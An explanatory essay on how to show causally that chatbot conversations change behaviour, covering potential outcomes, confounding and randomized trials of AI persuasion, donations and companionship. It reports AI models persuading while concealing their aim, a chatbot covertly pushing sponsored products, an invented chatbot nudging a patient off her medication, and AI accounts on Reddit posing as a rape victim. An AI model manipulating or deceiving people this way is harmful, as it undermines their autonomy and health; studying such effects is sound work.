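# How to show that a conversation with an AI system changed what a person did

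## Stating the causal claim before choosing a method

After talking with a chatbot, people sometimes sign a petition, give money, stop taking a medicine or, in the worst cases, harm themselves. Whether the conversation caused the act is a question of causal inference, the study of how to tell a cause from something that merely came first. Political scientists approach this question with experiments and epidemiologists with data on large populations, while courts usually have to answer it for one person. The question concerns behaviour change, meaning a difference in what a person does rather than in what they believe, feel or intend.

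*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a persuasive chat with an AI model made British adults more likely to sign a real petition than an AI chat on a neutral topic did, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. A widow made a very different claim in the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* in March 2023, when she said that without his conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, her husband would still be here. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites the case as an example of a chatbot manipulating a user.

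The petition result covers thousands of people but does not show which of them the chat influenced. The widow's statement is about one man, and nobody can observe what he would have done without the chatbot. Evidence that would settle one claim could leave the other unresolved.

### One person, two outcomes

In an invented example, a 52-year-old woman named Nora takes a daily tablet prescribed for high blood pressure. She has felt dizzy for two weeks, and last weekend she skipped two doses. On Monday she asks a general-purpose chatbot whether the tablet could be the reason, and she comes back to it every evening for a week. In most of its replies, the chatbot agrees that the tablet is a likely cause. On the fifth evening it adds that some people control their blood pressure with diet and exercise. It never suggests speaking to her doctor or a pharmacist. The next Monday she stops taking the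 tablet, and 30 days later she has not gone back to it.

Let Y = 1 if Nora stops and Y = 0 if she carries on. In the notation of potential outcomes, Y(1) is what she does if she has the week of conversations, and Y(0) is what she does if she has some alternative instead. The statistician Jerzy Neyman devised the idea in 1923 for agricultural field trials, and Donald Rubin popularized it in the 1970s, as *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) recounts. The effect of the conversations on Nora is Y(1) − Y(0). She had the conversations and stopped, so Y(1) = 1. Y(0) is the counterfactual, what she would have done under the alternative. The conversations caused her to stop if Y(0) = 0, but if Y(0) = 1, she would have stopped anyway and they had no effect on whether she stopped.

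Nobody can observe both what Nora does after using the chatbot and what she would have done without it. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. It hardly matters for a light switch, because anyone who flicks it a few times will believe they know what the lamp does in either position. That belief assumes that the lamp behaves the same way each time and that earlier flicks have no lasting effect. But Nora remembers what she read, so a week without the chatbot after a week with it would not show what she would have done had she never opened it.

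Holland's statistical solution is to give the conversation to some people and the alternative to others, then compare the two groups' mean outcomes. The difference estimates the average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the average over a population. The simple version assumes that one person's exposure doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, which fails if Nora passes the advice on to her sister. Holland also points out that when effects vary a great deal from one person to the next, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the person of interest.

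In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk with users who posted toxic comments. A sizable minority reflected on their conduct, and some voiced a willingness to change. The transcripts alone would have suggested that the conversations worked, but the users who had them showed no detectable change in behaviour compared with a control group. Improvement in some users could have cancelled out worsening in others, but when the researchers looked for this, they found that a reflective conversation predicted later behaviour no better than a hostile one.

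### Exposure, comparator, outcome and time window

"The chatbot made Nora stop her medicine" can't be tested until someone specifies the comparator, which is what she would have had instead. Without it, Y(0) is undefined. The comparator might be no chatbot, a neutral chat, a page of static text, another model or another reply. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and with chatbots the choice of comparator can reverse the answer.

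The first alternative is that Nora would not have used a chatbot. She would still be dizzy and still have a phone, so she might search the web or ring the pharmacist instead. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of substitution. The study randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Some of the people on the long break wrote that they had turned to friends, family or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. The control group also gave up AI for a day, partly to keep the two groups from dropping out at different rates, so the experiment compares a long break with a very short one.

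A different claim assumes that Nora would otherwise have used a safer model. She still opens a chatbot on Monday and asks about her dizziness, but this system refers questions about stopping medicines to a pharmacist. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) call the effect of switching systems a policy effect, where a policy is the whole set of rules a system uses to turn the conversation so far into its next message.

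A third possibility is "she would have received a different reply". The model and the first four evenings stay the same, and only the message about diet and exercise changes. Fresh and Shin treat this as the effect of a message given its history. It is the narrowest of the claims, and the chatbot's side of it is easy to study because an engineer can restore a model to the same point in a transcript and run it again. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced a concerning chatbot message with a safer one, regenerated the chatbot's next reply, and found that the new reply scored as less concerning. But the outcome in that test is another chatbot message, and rerunning the model can't show what a human reader would have done.

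Whether the conversations caused Nora to stop her tablets depends on what they are compared with. Suppose that without any chatbot she would have found a patients' forum and stopped on the same Monday, and that with the safer model she would have rung the pharmacist and kept taking them. Then the conversations caused her to stop relative to the safer model, but not relative to no chatbot. A company choosing between two versions of its product needs the comparison with the safer model, while a health service deciding whether to warn patients off chatbots altogether needs the comparison with no chatbot. In the petition experiments, the comparison with a neutral chat separates the effect of the persuasion from any effect of simply talking with an AI for a few minutes, but it does not show whether a leaflet would have worked as well.

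The claim should also specify the exposure, which could be the fifth evening's reply, that whole evening or the full week. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a woman who took 80 milligrams of the cholesterol drug Lipitor every day for three years and developed diabetes. Asking whether she developed it because she took 80 milligrams rather than 40 involves a different counterfactual from asking whether she developed it because she took the drug for three years rather than two.

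The claim also needs to specify the outcome and the time by which it must happen. Nora leaving her tablets in the packet is behaviour, while telling the chatbot that she plans to stop is only a stated intention. If she would have stopped by the summer anyway, it is false that she would never have stopped without the conversation, but it may be true that she would not have stopped that month. Dawid and Musio note that the time window matters most when the outcome is death. Since everyone dies, we can only say that a person would not have died by a certain time without some exposure, not that they would never have died.

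With the blanks filled in, the claim about Nora might be that her conversations with this model caused her to stop her tablets within a week of the last one and stay off them for 30 days, compared with what she would have done after spending the same seven evenings with a model that refers medication questions to a pharmacist. This wording is clumsy, but unlike the short version, it is specific enough to be shown false.

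### Confounding and reverse causation

The easiest evidence to gather comes from comparing people who used a chatbot with people who did not, but the two groups usually differed beforehand. Confounding occurs when a common cause of chatbot use and the behaviour makes them correlated, even if neither causes the other. Nora's dizziness is a likely example, because it gave her a reason both to ask about the tablet and to stop taking it. Dawid and Musio describe a doctor who gives one of two treatments mainly to sicker patients. That treatment will look worse even if the two work equally well.

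Some invented figures show how large the error can get. Suppose that 30 percent of people who discuss their medicine with a chatbot stop taking it, against 12 percent of people who do not. The gap is 18 points. Now suppose that 25 percent of the chatbot users would have stopped without any chatbot, because they were the ones with side effects. The conversations then account for 5 of the 18 points, and the other 13 were there from the start. Holland writes the relation, for an effect that is the same for everyone, in this form:

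observed difference = average effect + (average Y(0) among users − average Y(0) among non-users)

The part in brackets is the confounding. Random assignment removes it, apart from chance differences, because a coin toss is unrelated to anyone's dizziness.

Zhao and colleagues argue that observational studies, which record what people do without assigning anything, cannot separate the effects of AI from differences that existed before. Dawid and Musio's rule seems better. It allows a meaningful comparison if the analyst knows how people came to receive the exposure and has data on the characteristics that drove the choice. These conditions are hard to meet for chatbots. A pharmacy record might show that Nora stopped collecting her tablets, but it would probably not show that she had felt dizzy.

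Even in a randomized experiment, comparing people by how their conversations went can introduce confounding, because the user writes half of the conversation. Fresh and Shin imagine an experiment that assigns people to a rude chatbot. A therapist calms the exchange down, while an internet troll trades insults until it escalates. The comparison between assigned groups remains sound. But comparing people whose chats turned nasty with people whose chats stayed civil is confounded, because the two groups contain different kinds of people.

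Reverse causation means that the behaviour, or the state of mind behind it, comes first and leads to the chatbot use. Nora skipped two doses before she wrote to the chatbot. Perhaps she had already half decided and was looking for agreement. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for twelve months and found that people who felt less socially connected later increased their social use of chatbots. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, chatbot use also predicted later loneliness. They call their analyses exploratory, but a one-off survey could not have separated the two directions.

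Dates in the record help show whether the conversation came before the action. The coding instructions in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, exclude any action that a user took before talking to the AI and require the user to connect the action to something in the chat. Both rules are sensible, but the second measures what users believe about their own motives. Nora could sincerely credit the chatbot even if she had already been about to stop.

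### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Suppose Nora's neighbour, who takes the same tablet, wonders whether a week with the chatbot would make her more likely to stop taking it. She is asking about the possible effects of a cause, and a good trial on similar people comes close to answering her question. Nora's doctor wants to know whether the conversations were the reason for something that has already happened. Dawid and Musio call these problems "effects of causes" and "causes of effects", and argue that they need different tools.

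The backward question is awkward because no event remains to be discovered. Everyone may agree that Nora had the conversations and that she stopped, yet disagree about whether one caused the other. The answer depends on Y(0), what she would have done without the conversations, which nobody will ever see. Holland concentrated on the effects of causes because statistics can measure them. That is a reasonable choice for a statistician, but it is little help to a family or a court, whose question usually starts from the harm.

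Lawyers and epidemiologists make a closely related distinction between general and specific causation. General causation is the claim that a kind of exposure can cause a kind of outcome in people, and specific causation is the claim that it did so in a particular person. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, explains that epidemiology addresses the general question. Epidemiologists often have to do this without experiments, because researchers cannot ethically give people an exposure they suspect is harmful. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) makes that point about toxic substances, and it applies equally to a chatbot that talks patients out of taking their medicines.

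In the Lipitor litigation, the claims of general and specific causation failed separately. More than three thousand women sued the drug's maker, Pfizer, saying that Lipitor had given them diabetes. According to Dawid and Musio, the court held that the plaintiffs had not established general causation at doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams. They report that the court accepted that it could consider general causation at 80 milligrams, but then found specific causation unproven in the two individual cases it examined closely.

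*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) defines specific causation in terms of potential outcomes. For Nora, it means that she would stop if she had the conversation, Y(1) = 1, and would not stop without it, Y(0) = 0. General causation requires only that this be true of some people. A sound trial with a positive average effect proves that it is, because the average could not be positive if the conversations never caused anyone to stop. It may also be true when the average effect is zero, since the conversations may have prevented as many people from stopping as they caused to stop. We cannot tell from either result whether Nora is one of the people whom the conversation caused to stop. Group data can support at most a probability of causation, which is the chance that a person who was exposed and acted would not have acted without the exposure, and usually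 they give only a range for it. This gap between group and individual evidence matters in practice. Julia Smakman (2026), writing for the policy institute CEPA, lists proof of causation among the obstacles facing an injured chatbot user in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

The table pairs the main kinds of claim with the methods that can address them.

| Claim | In Nora's case | Methods that can address it |
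|---|---|---|
| One conversation changes behaviour on average | Does one chat about side effects make patients more likely to stop? | Randomized trial of a single conversation |
| Weeks of use change behaviour on average | Does a week of such chats do so? | Randomized trial over weeks; with more risk of confounding, a panel, which measures the same people repeatedly |
| One model changes behaviour more than another | Do fewer patients stop with the safer model? | Random assignment of users to versions inside the product, with a log of who received which |
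| One reply changes behaviour more than another | Would patients act differently without the message about diet and exercise? | Random variation of replies inside the product; rerunning the model shows only the chatbot's side |
| This conversation caused this person's act | Did the week of chats cause Nora to stop? | Transcript analysis (reconstructing and coding the record of the chat), combined with group effects from people like her |

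## Running a randomized trial of a single conversation

The simplest claim in the table is that one conversation changes what people do on average. To test it, researchers recruit volunteers, use a computer to randomly assign them to chat with a persuasive model or get the comparator, and count how many people in each group then act. The two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show how each step works and where it can go wrong.

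### The steps of a trial

The choice of control group comes first because it determines what the result will mean. In the petition experiments, the control group chatted with an AI model through the same interface, but about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. This cancels out any effect of simply talking with an AI. But only the treatment group discussed the cause, so the measured effect combines the model's persuasion with any effect of having just thought about the issue. A third group that discussed the cause with a neutral model would have separated the two.

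An online shopping experiment shows how useful an extra comparison group can be. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle title to receive after the study. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored without telling the readers. Readers chose a sponsored title 22.4 percent of the time with an ordinary search page that placed sponsored titles near the top, 26.8 percent with a chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally, and 61.2 percent with a chatbot instructed to push them. The persuasive chatbot raised the rate by 38.8 percentage points over search. Switching from search to the neutral chatbot raised it by only 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation used static text as the control, which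 is a different comparison from either of these.

Researchers must next choose an act to count that they can observe. In the petition experiments, participants who said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign group, and click a button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The petitions were real, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of mother pigs.

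The act also has to be one that some people do and others don't, or the conversation can't make a difference. Salvi and colleagues let readers swap the book they had chosen for cash. In a pilot, almost everyone took $2, so the researchers cut the offer to $1, and about 35 percent kept the book.

Before collecting data, careful researchers preregister the trial by filing a dated plan that names the outcomes, the sample size and the main analysis. The first petition experiment had six outcomes, and without a plan a team could report whichever one changed most. Preregistration also separates predictions from patterns noticed afterwards. The comparison of attitudes with behaviour was exploratory in the first petition experiment, so Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered it for the second. A plan keeps failed predictions on the record too. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that a "Sponsored"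 label and a warning would weaken the chatbot's influence, but the share choosing a sponsored title fell only from 61.2 to 55.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The next step is to assign participants to conversations at random. In the first petition experiment, the software sent about a fifth of participants to the neutral chat and the rest to one of several persuasive prompts. It also randomly chose the petition, the AI model and the size of each person's study bonus. Participants rated their support for the petition before the chat began, because the conversation could have influenced a later rating.

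Randomization keeps the groups comparable only if people stay in the study. If a persuasive chat annoys people who dislike the cause, and they close the window before they reach the petition, the people left in that group will be friendlier to the cause than those in the control group, which reintroduces confounding. In the first petition experiment, 339 of 8,412 people (4.0 percent) dropped out after assignment, and in the second, 301 of 10,317 (2.9 percent) did. The researchers found no sign that dropout varied with the model or the persuasion strategy. If each group in the first experiment lost 4 percent, the worst case is that nobody missing from the persuasion group would have signed and everybody missing from the control group would have. The effect would then fall from 12.8 points to about 8.

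Uneven dropout needs a different check, such as Lee bounds. This method trims the group that kept more of its members until both groups have kept the same share. Removing that group's highest scorers gives one estimate of the effect, removing its lowest scorers gives another, and the two estimates are the ends of a range. In two of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people with a human partner left more often than people with an AI partner. The researchers calculated Lee bounds, and the whole range stayed above zero.

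The estimate is close to the simple difference in signing rates between the two groups. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted it for each person's earlier support for the petition and the campaign group. Random assignment had already dealt with confounding, so the adjustment mainly reduces noise.

A larger sample does more to reduce the margin of error. For an act that about half of people perform, groups of 6,400 and 1,600, roughly the sizes in the first petition experiment, give a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. Two groups of 45 give a margin of about 21 points, which could hide an effect as large as either petition result.

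### What the petition experiments found

In all, 14,779 UK adults took part, some of them in both experiments. The chats averaged about five exchanges and seven minutes. The models had instructions to get a signature without revealing that aim. Signing rose by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could give away part of a bonus worth between 50p and £4, and those who had the persuasive chat gave 8p more on average, or 4.9 percent of the bonus. When the researchers offered to redirect the money to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, those participants were 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the campaign group. In the second experiment, each participant had 25p to allocate, and the persuasive chat made people 6.1 points more likely to choose the campaign group.

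The weakest result came from the task that took the most effort. Participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the campaign group, at 3p a click, and the persuasive chat added 2.3 clicks. Part of that increase came from a single petition, on child poverty, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left that petition out. This was only one rather dull task, but it is a reason to doubt that the effect on signing would carry over to acts that take work.

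The second experiment compared eight strategies. One had the model help people plan when and how they would act, another led them through a series of small commitments, and a third asked them to imagine regretting that they had done nothing. All eight increased petition signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, and the most effective let the model choose among the other seven. Better strategies can't explain the whole rise from the first experiment to the second, because a prompt that simply supplied facts about the issue was used in both, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16.2. Some of the petitions and most of the models had also changed, and the design can't show which change made the prompt more effective.

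### Why a change of mind is weak evidence of an act

Much of the research on AI persuasion measures only attitudes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 participants on 707 political issues. Such results may not predict what people do.

The petition experiments directly test whether the chats that increased support for the petition the most also led to the most signatures. If they had, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing would have been close to 1. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

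These correlations are not decisive. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight points the range is wider. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which would make any link hard to detect.

Supplying facts was especially effective at changing attitudes but not at winning signatures. In the first experiment, the prompt that supplied facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other prompts, yet the effect on signing was about the same (12 and 13 points). In the second, it was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for winning signatures. The amount that participants said they had learned correlated strongly with the effects on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85) but not with the effects on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

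Attitudes and signing both rose on average, so a trial that measures attitudes can still correctly show that a model influences people. But it can't reliably show which model, prompt or safeguard matters most for behaviour. Of these eight strategies, the factual one changed attitudes the most but won the fewest signatures, so a company that banned it as especially dangerous because of its effect on attitudes would have kept the seven that had more effect on signing.

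Attitudes moved mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the rise in signing came mostly from those who already had. This makes sense if people sign only when they already agree strongly. Someone who goes from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale has changed their mind a good deal but still has little reason to sign. Someone who started at 6 may never have got round to signing, and a seven-minute chat followed by a sign-up page gives them a chance to. Political scientists call the first process persuasion and the second mobilization. The analysis was exploratory, but a further check suggested that the pattern was not just a result of supporters having no room left to move on the attitude scale.

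The petition experiments can't show whether the same pattern holds for medicines. If it did, a chat like Nora's would most affect people who, like her, had already started skipping doses.

### Two trials with donations

In a trial published in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour. The 2,888 participants chatted by text with a canvasser, with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI on a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. Afterwards they decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

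Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised giving by 6.6p per person and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The difference was 14.7p, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. Without the neutral chat, nobody could tell whether the AI had encouraged giving or the canvassers had discouraged it.

The setting probably favoured the AI because everyone had to type and the canvassers could not paste in prepared text, so the result may not hold for face-to-face fundraising. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and asked again. They could not detect any effect of the earlier chats, with either the AI or the canvassers, on this later decision.

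The other donation study had a weaker design and settled little. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 360 people to a three-minute chat with one of eight versions of a chatbot. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional, and all asked for donations to a wildlife charity. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight versions (p = .07). When participants divided the money between the wildlife charity and one they already liked, the overall test was borderline (p = .05), but no two versions differed significantly from each other. Pessimistic chatbots drew slightly more money than optimistic ones (p = .05), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

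A chatbot's personality may still affect giving, because each version had only about 45 participants, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. Some of the personalities were also hard to recognize. In a separate check, only about a quarter of people recognized the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive. The study also can't show whether the chatbots raised donations at all, because every participant talked to one. The €10 that people gave away was virtual and the charity was fictional, so the outcome is closer to a stated intention than to behaviour. Genç and colleagues found that each extra point of trust in the chatbot was associated with about one more euro in donations, but they did not assign trust at random, and trusting people may be more generous anyway.

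### How a sound trial can still mislead

Participants who guess the purpose of a study may do what they think the researchers want. Giving the control group a neutral chat does not solve this, because only the persuasion group hears a case for signing. It helps to measure an act that requires more commitment. A person who merely wants to be agreeable can easily tick a box in favour of a cause, but may hesitate to give a campaign group their email address. A signature given out of politeness is still a real signature, but participants may be polite only because they are taking a survey, so the same chat at home might not produce one.

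Salvi and colleagues checked in several ways whether people were merely complying. They asked whether the system had favoured certain books, and only 22.3 percent of people who had used the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, which matters because it is hard to comply with a wish you haven't noticed. When they offered the dollar in place of the book, people in the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as everyone else. They then revealed which titles were sponsored and repeated the offer, and the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. When they instructed the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer people noticed any bias (14.6 percent), yet 40.7 percent chose a sponsored title, about twice the rate expected by chance. These results make mere compliance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that the choice mattered much to anyone, since more than 60 percent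 of people in every group preferred the dollar.

Hackenburg and colleagues add that an effect lasting for months is unlikely to come from participants telling researchers what they want to hear. In their experiments on political attitudes, an initial AI effect of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9 after five to ten months but was still detectable. This argument doesn't help with donations, where they detected no lasting effect.

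Participants in the petition experiments were also paid about £12 an hour, whereas a real campaign would first have to get strangers to start chatting. If one person in twenty accepted the invitation, and the chat had its full 12.8-point effect on them, signing would rise by only 0.64 points among everyone invited. Researchers can measure this smaller effect by randomizing the invitation and counting everyone they invited, including those who ignored it. Low uptake matters less for someone like Nora, who opened the chatbot without any prompting.

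Most of the acts in these trials also required little of participants. Signing a petition takes little time, and the donations came from money that the researchers had just given them. A trial can test whether the effect holds at higher stakes by varying the stakes at random, as the first petition experiment did with its bonuses. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, the persuasive chat raised giving by 12p. This is between 3 and 6 percent of the bonus, about the same as the 4.9 percent overall, so the effect did not fall sharply as the sums grew. But £4 is a small sum, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for something like vaccination.

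An unrepresentative sample can also distort the average if the effect varies from person to person, as the effect on signing did. The petition, canvasser and personality studies all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the personality study accepted only people who had given to charity before. Suppose that a chat raises signing by 20 percentage points among supporters of a cause and by 4 points among everyone else. The average effect would be 12 points in a sample where half the people are supporters, but 5.6 points in a country where one person in ten is.

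Researchers can reweight their results to match the population if they measured the characteristic that matters. They can also leave out each petition in turn to test whether a result depends on one topic. The effect on signing in the second petition experiment held up in this test, but the clicking result in the first did not.

### Harm and consent

No ethics committee should let researchers assign patients like Nora to a chatbot that encourages them to stop taking their tablets, let alone run such a trial with self-harm as the outcome. Studying rare acts would also require very large trials. If 1 person in 10,000 would ordinarily do something and a conversation doubled that rate, a trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Trials of single conversations therefore measure minor acts, and applying their results to serious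 ones means extrapolating.

Even mild persuasion usually involves some concealment. In the petition experiments, the models hid their aim, but participants had given informed consent to take part in a study and the researchers debriefed them afterwards. A University of Zurich team ran an experiment without participants' consent on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using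 AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had reviewed every comment for harm, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

The experiment avoided several weaknesses of survey trials because the forum's users were not working for pay, did not know they were in a study, and had come to discuss something they cared about. But the secrecy that made it realistic also denied them the chance to refuse. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking with people. The moderators, who filed a complaint with the university, told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached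 them first.

The university first responded that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Its ethics committee had advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed it. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised stricter review. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. By late May 2025 the researchers had apologized and said they would not publish the results, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

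The study also had scientific problems. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticizes it for failing to control for other bots, trolls and deleted posts, and for switching to personalized replies without new approval. The study measured success by the "delta", a symbol that posters award to comments that changed their view. A delta records a change of opinion, so even a flawless version of the experiment could not have shown whether the comments changed what anyone did away from the forum.

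## Running a trial over weeks of use

A trial of one seven-minute chat can't show the effect of talking to a chatbot every evening for a week, as Nora did. Longer trials can, but researchers have less control over them. In a single session, nearly everyone has the conversation they were assigned. Over several weeks, some people assigned to a chatbot stop using it, some people in the control group use one anyway, and those who keep using it decide how long to talk.

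### Being assigned a chatbot and using one

In a hypothetical trial, researchers choose 1,000 people at random and offer them a chatbot that encourages walking. They offer another 1,000 people nothing. In the first group, 600 people use the chatbot regularly. In the second, 100 people find a similar chatbot on their own. Six weeks later, 23 percent of the first group walk every day, compared with 20 percent of the second.

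The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as the computer assigned them, here 3 percentage points. It includes everyone, even the 400 people who ignored the offer. People who ignore a walking coach probably differ from people who use one, so dropping the 400 would bring back confounding. Keeping them dilutes the estimate, however, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains.

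To estimate the effect of using the chatbot, researchers look at compliers, the people who use it if assigned to it and don't use it otherwise. Because the groups are alike, about 10 percent of each would use a chatbot whatever their assignment, and about 40 percent would not use one even if offered it. The other 50 percent are compliers. The 3-point difference means 30 extra walkers per 1,000 people. If the offer changed walking only by changing who used a chatbot, all 30 must come from the 500 compliers, which is 6 percent of them:

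complier effect = difference in outcome / difference in use = 3 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 6 points

Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist gave the first results on estimating this effect in 1994, according to *Complier General Causal Effect in Randomized Controlled Trials with One-Sided Noncompliance* (2025). The division depends on two assumptions, which *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (2025) calls the exclusion restriction and monotonicity. The exclusion restriction means that assignment affects the outcome only through use. Suppose the offer came with weekly reminders to exercise, and the reminders alone added 1 point to walking in the first group. The chatbot would then account for only 2 points, and the complier effect would be 4. Monotonicity means that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned. It would fail if, for example, being told to use the chatbot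 made someone give it up when they would otherwise have used it.

Even when both assumptions hold, the complier effect describes only people whose use depended on the offer. It leaves out the 10 percent who, like Nora, would have used a chatbot anyway. Researchers can learn about people like her by taking the chatbot away.

### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao and colleagues compared a fourteen-day break from AI with a one-day break. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Compared with the one-day group, people on the long break became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

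The researchers randomized the length of the break, so the comparison supports a causal claim, but the social outcomes were all self-reported. One reason for caution about such reports is that, at the follow-up, the long-break group reported much less AI use than the control group, but the ChatGPT logs that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The logs covered fewer people and only one product, so they don't prove the reports wrong.

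Among the people who finished the study, 81 percent of the long-break group complied fully. If nobody in the control group took a fourteen-day break, the complier effect would be 0.10 / 0.81, or about 0.12 standard deviations. This is probably too high, because it treats someone who slipped once in fourteen days as if they had taken no break at all. The payments may also violate the exclusion restriction. People in the long-break group earned $80 for complying, while those in the control group earned $5.71, and the extra money could have affected how people felt or how often they went out.

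### Heavy users and the dose problem

A link found inside a randomized trial may still be only a correlation if it involves something the researchers did not assign. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants decided how long they actually talked, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28.

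By the end of the study, people who had talked to the chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialized less and depended more on it emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the differences, because someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to the chatbot more and feel lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for that. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would need to run a trial that assigned some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

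The dose problem also affects the randomized comparison between voice and text. Fang and colleagues found that voice users were less lonely than text users after adjusting for time spent. But the assignment affected time spent, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Ten minutes a day was therefore more unusual for a text user, and text users who spent that long may have differed from voice users who did. Adjusting for something that happens after assignment can undo the benefit of randomizing. Comparing the groups without that adjustment avoids the problem.

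Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the study can't show how using one compares with not using one. Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports an earlier, week-long trial in which loneliness fell among people who used a companion chatbot. It also fell in the control group, so the decline alone didn't show that the chatbot helped. The evidence for a benefit came from comparing the two groups day by day, which showed significantly lower loneliness after chatbot use on four of the seven days.

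In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the 28-day trial to test whether the topic of conversation changes whom people want to confide in. Preferences shifted toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is better evidence of cause than the link with minutes of use. However, the outcome was still a stated preference, and the researchers did not record whom participants turned to the next time they were upset.

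### Randomizing how the chatbot behaves

Researchers can also vary how strongly the AI shows a particular behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with the user. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to make its replies warmer or colder, which they set at five strengths. The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether participants discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

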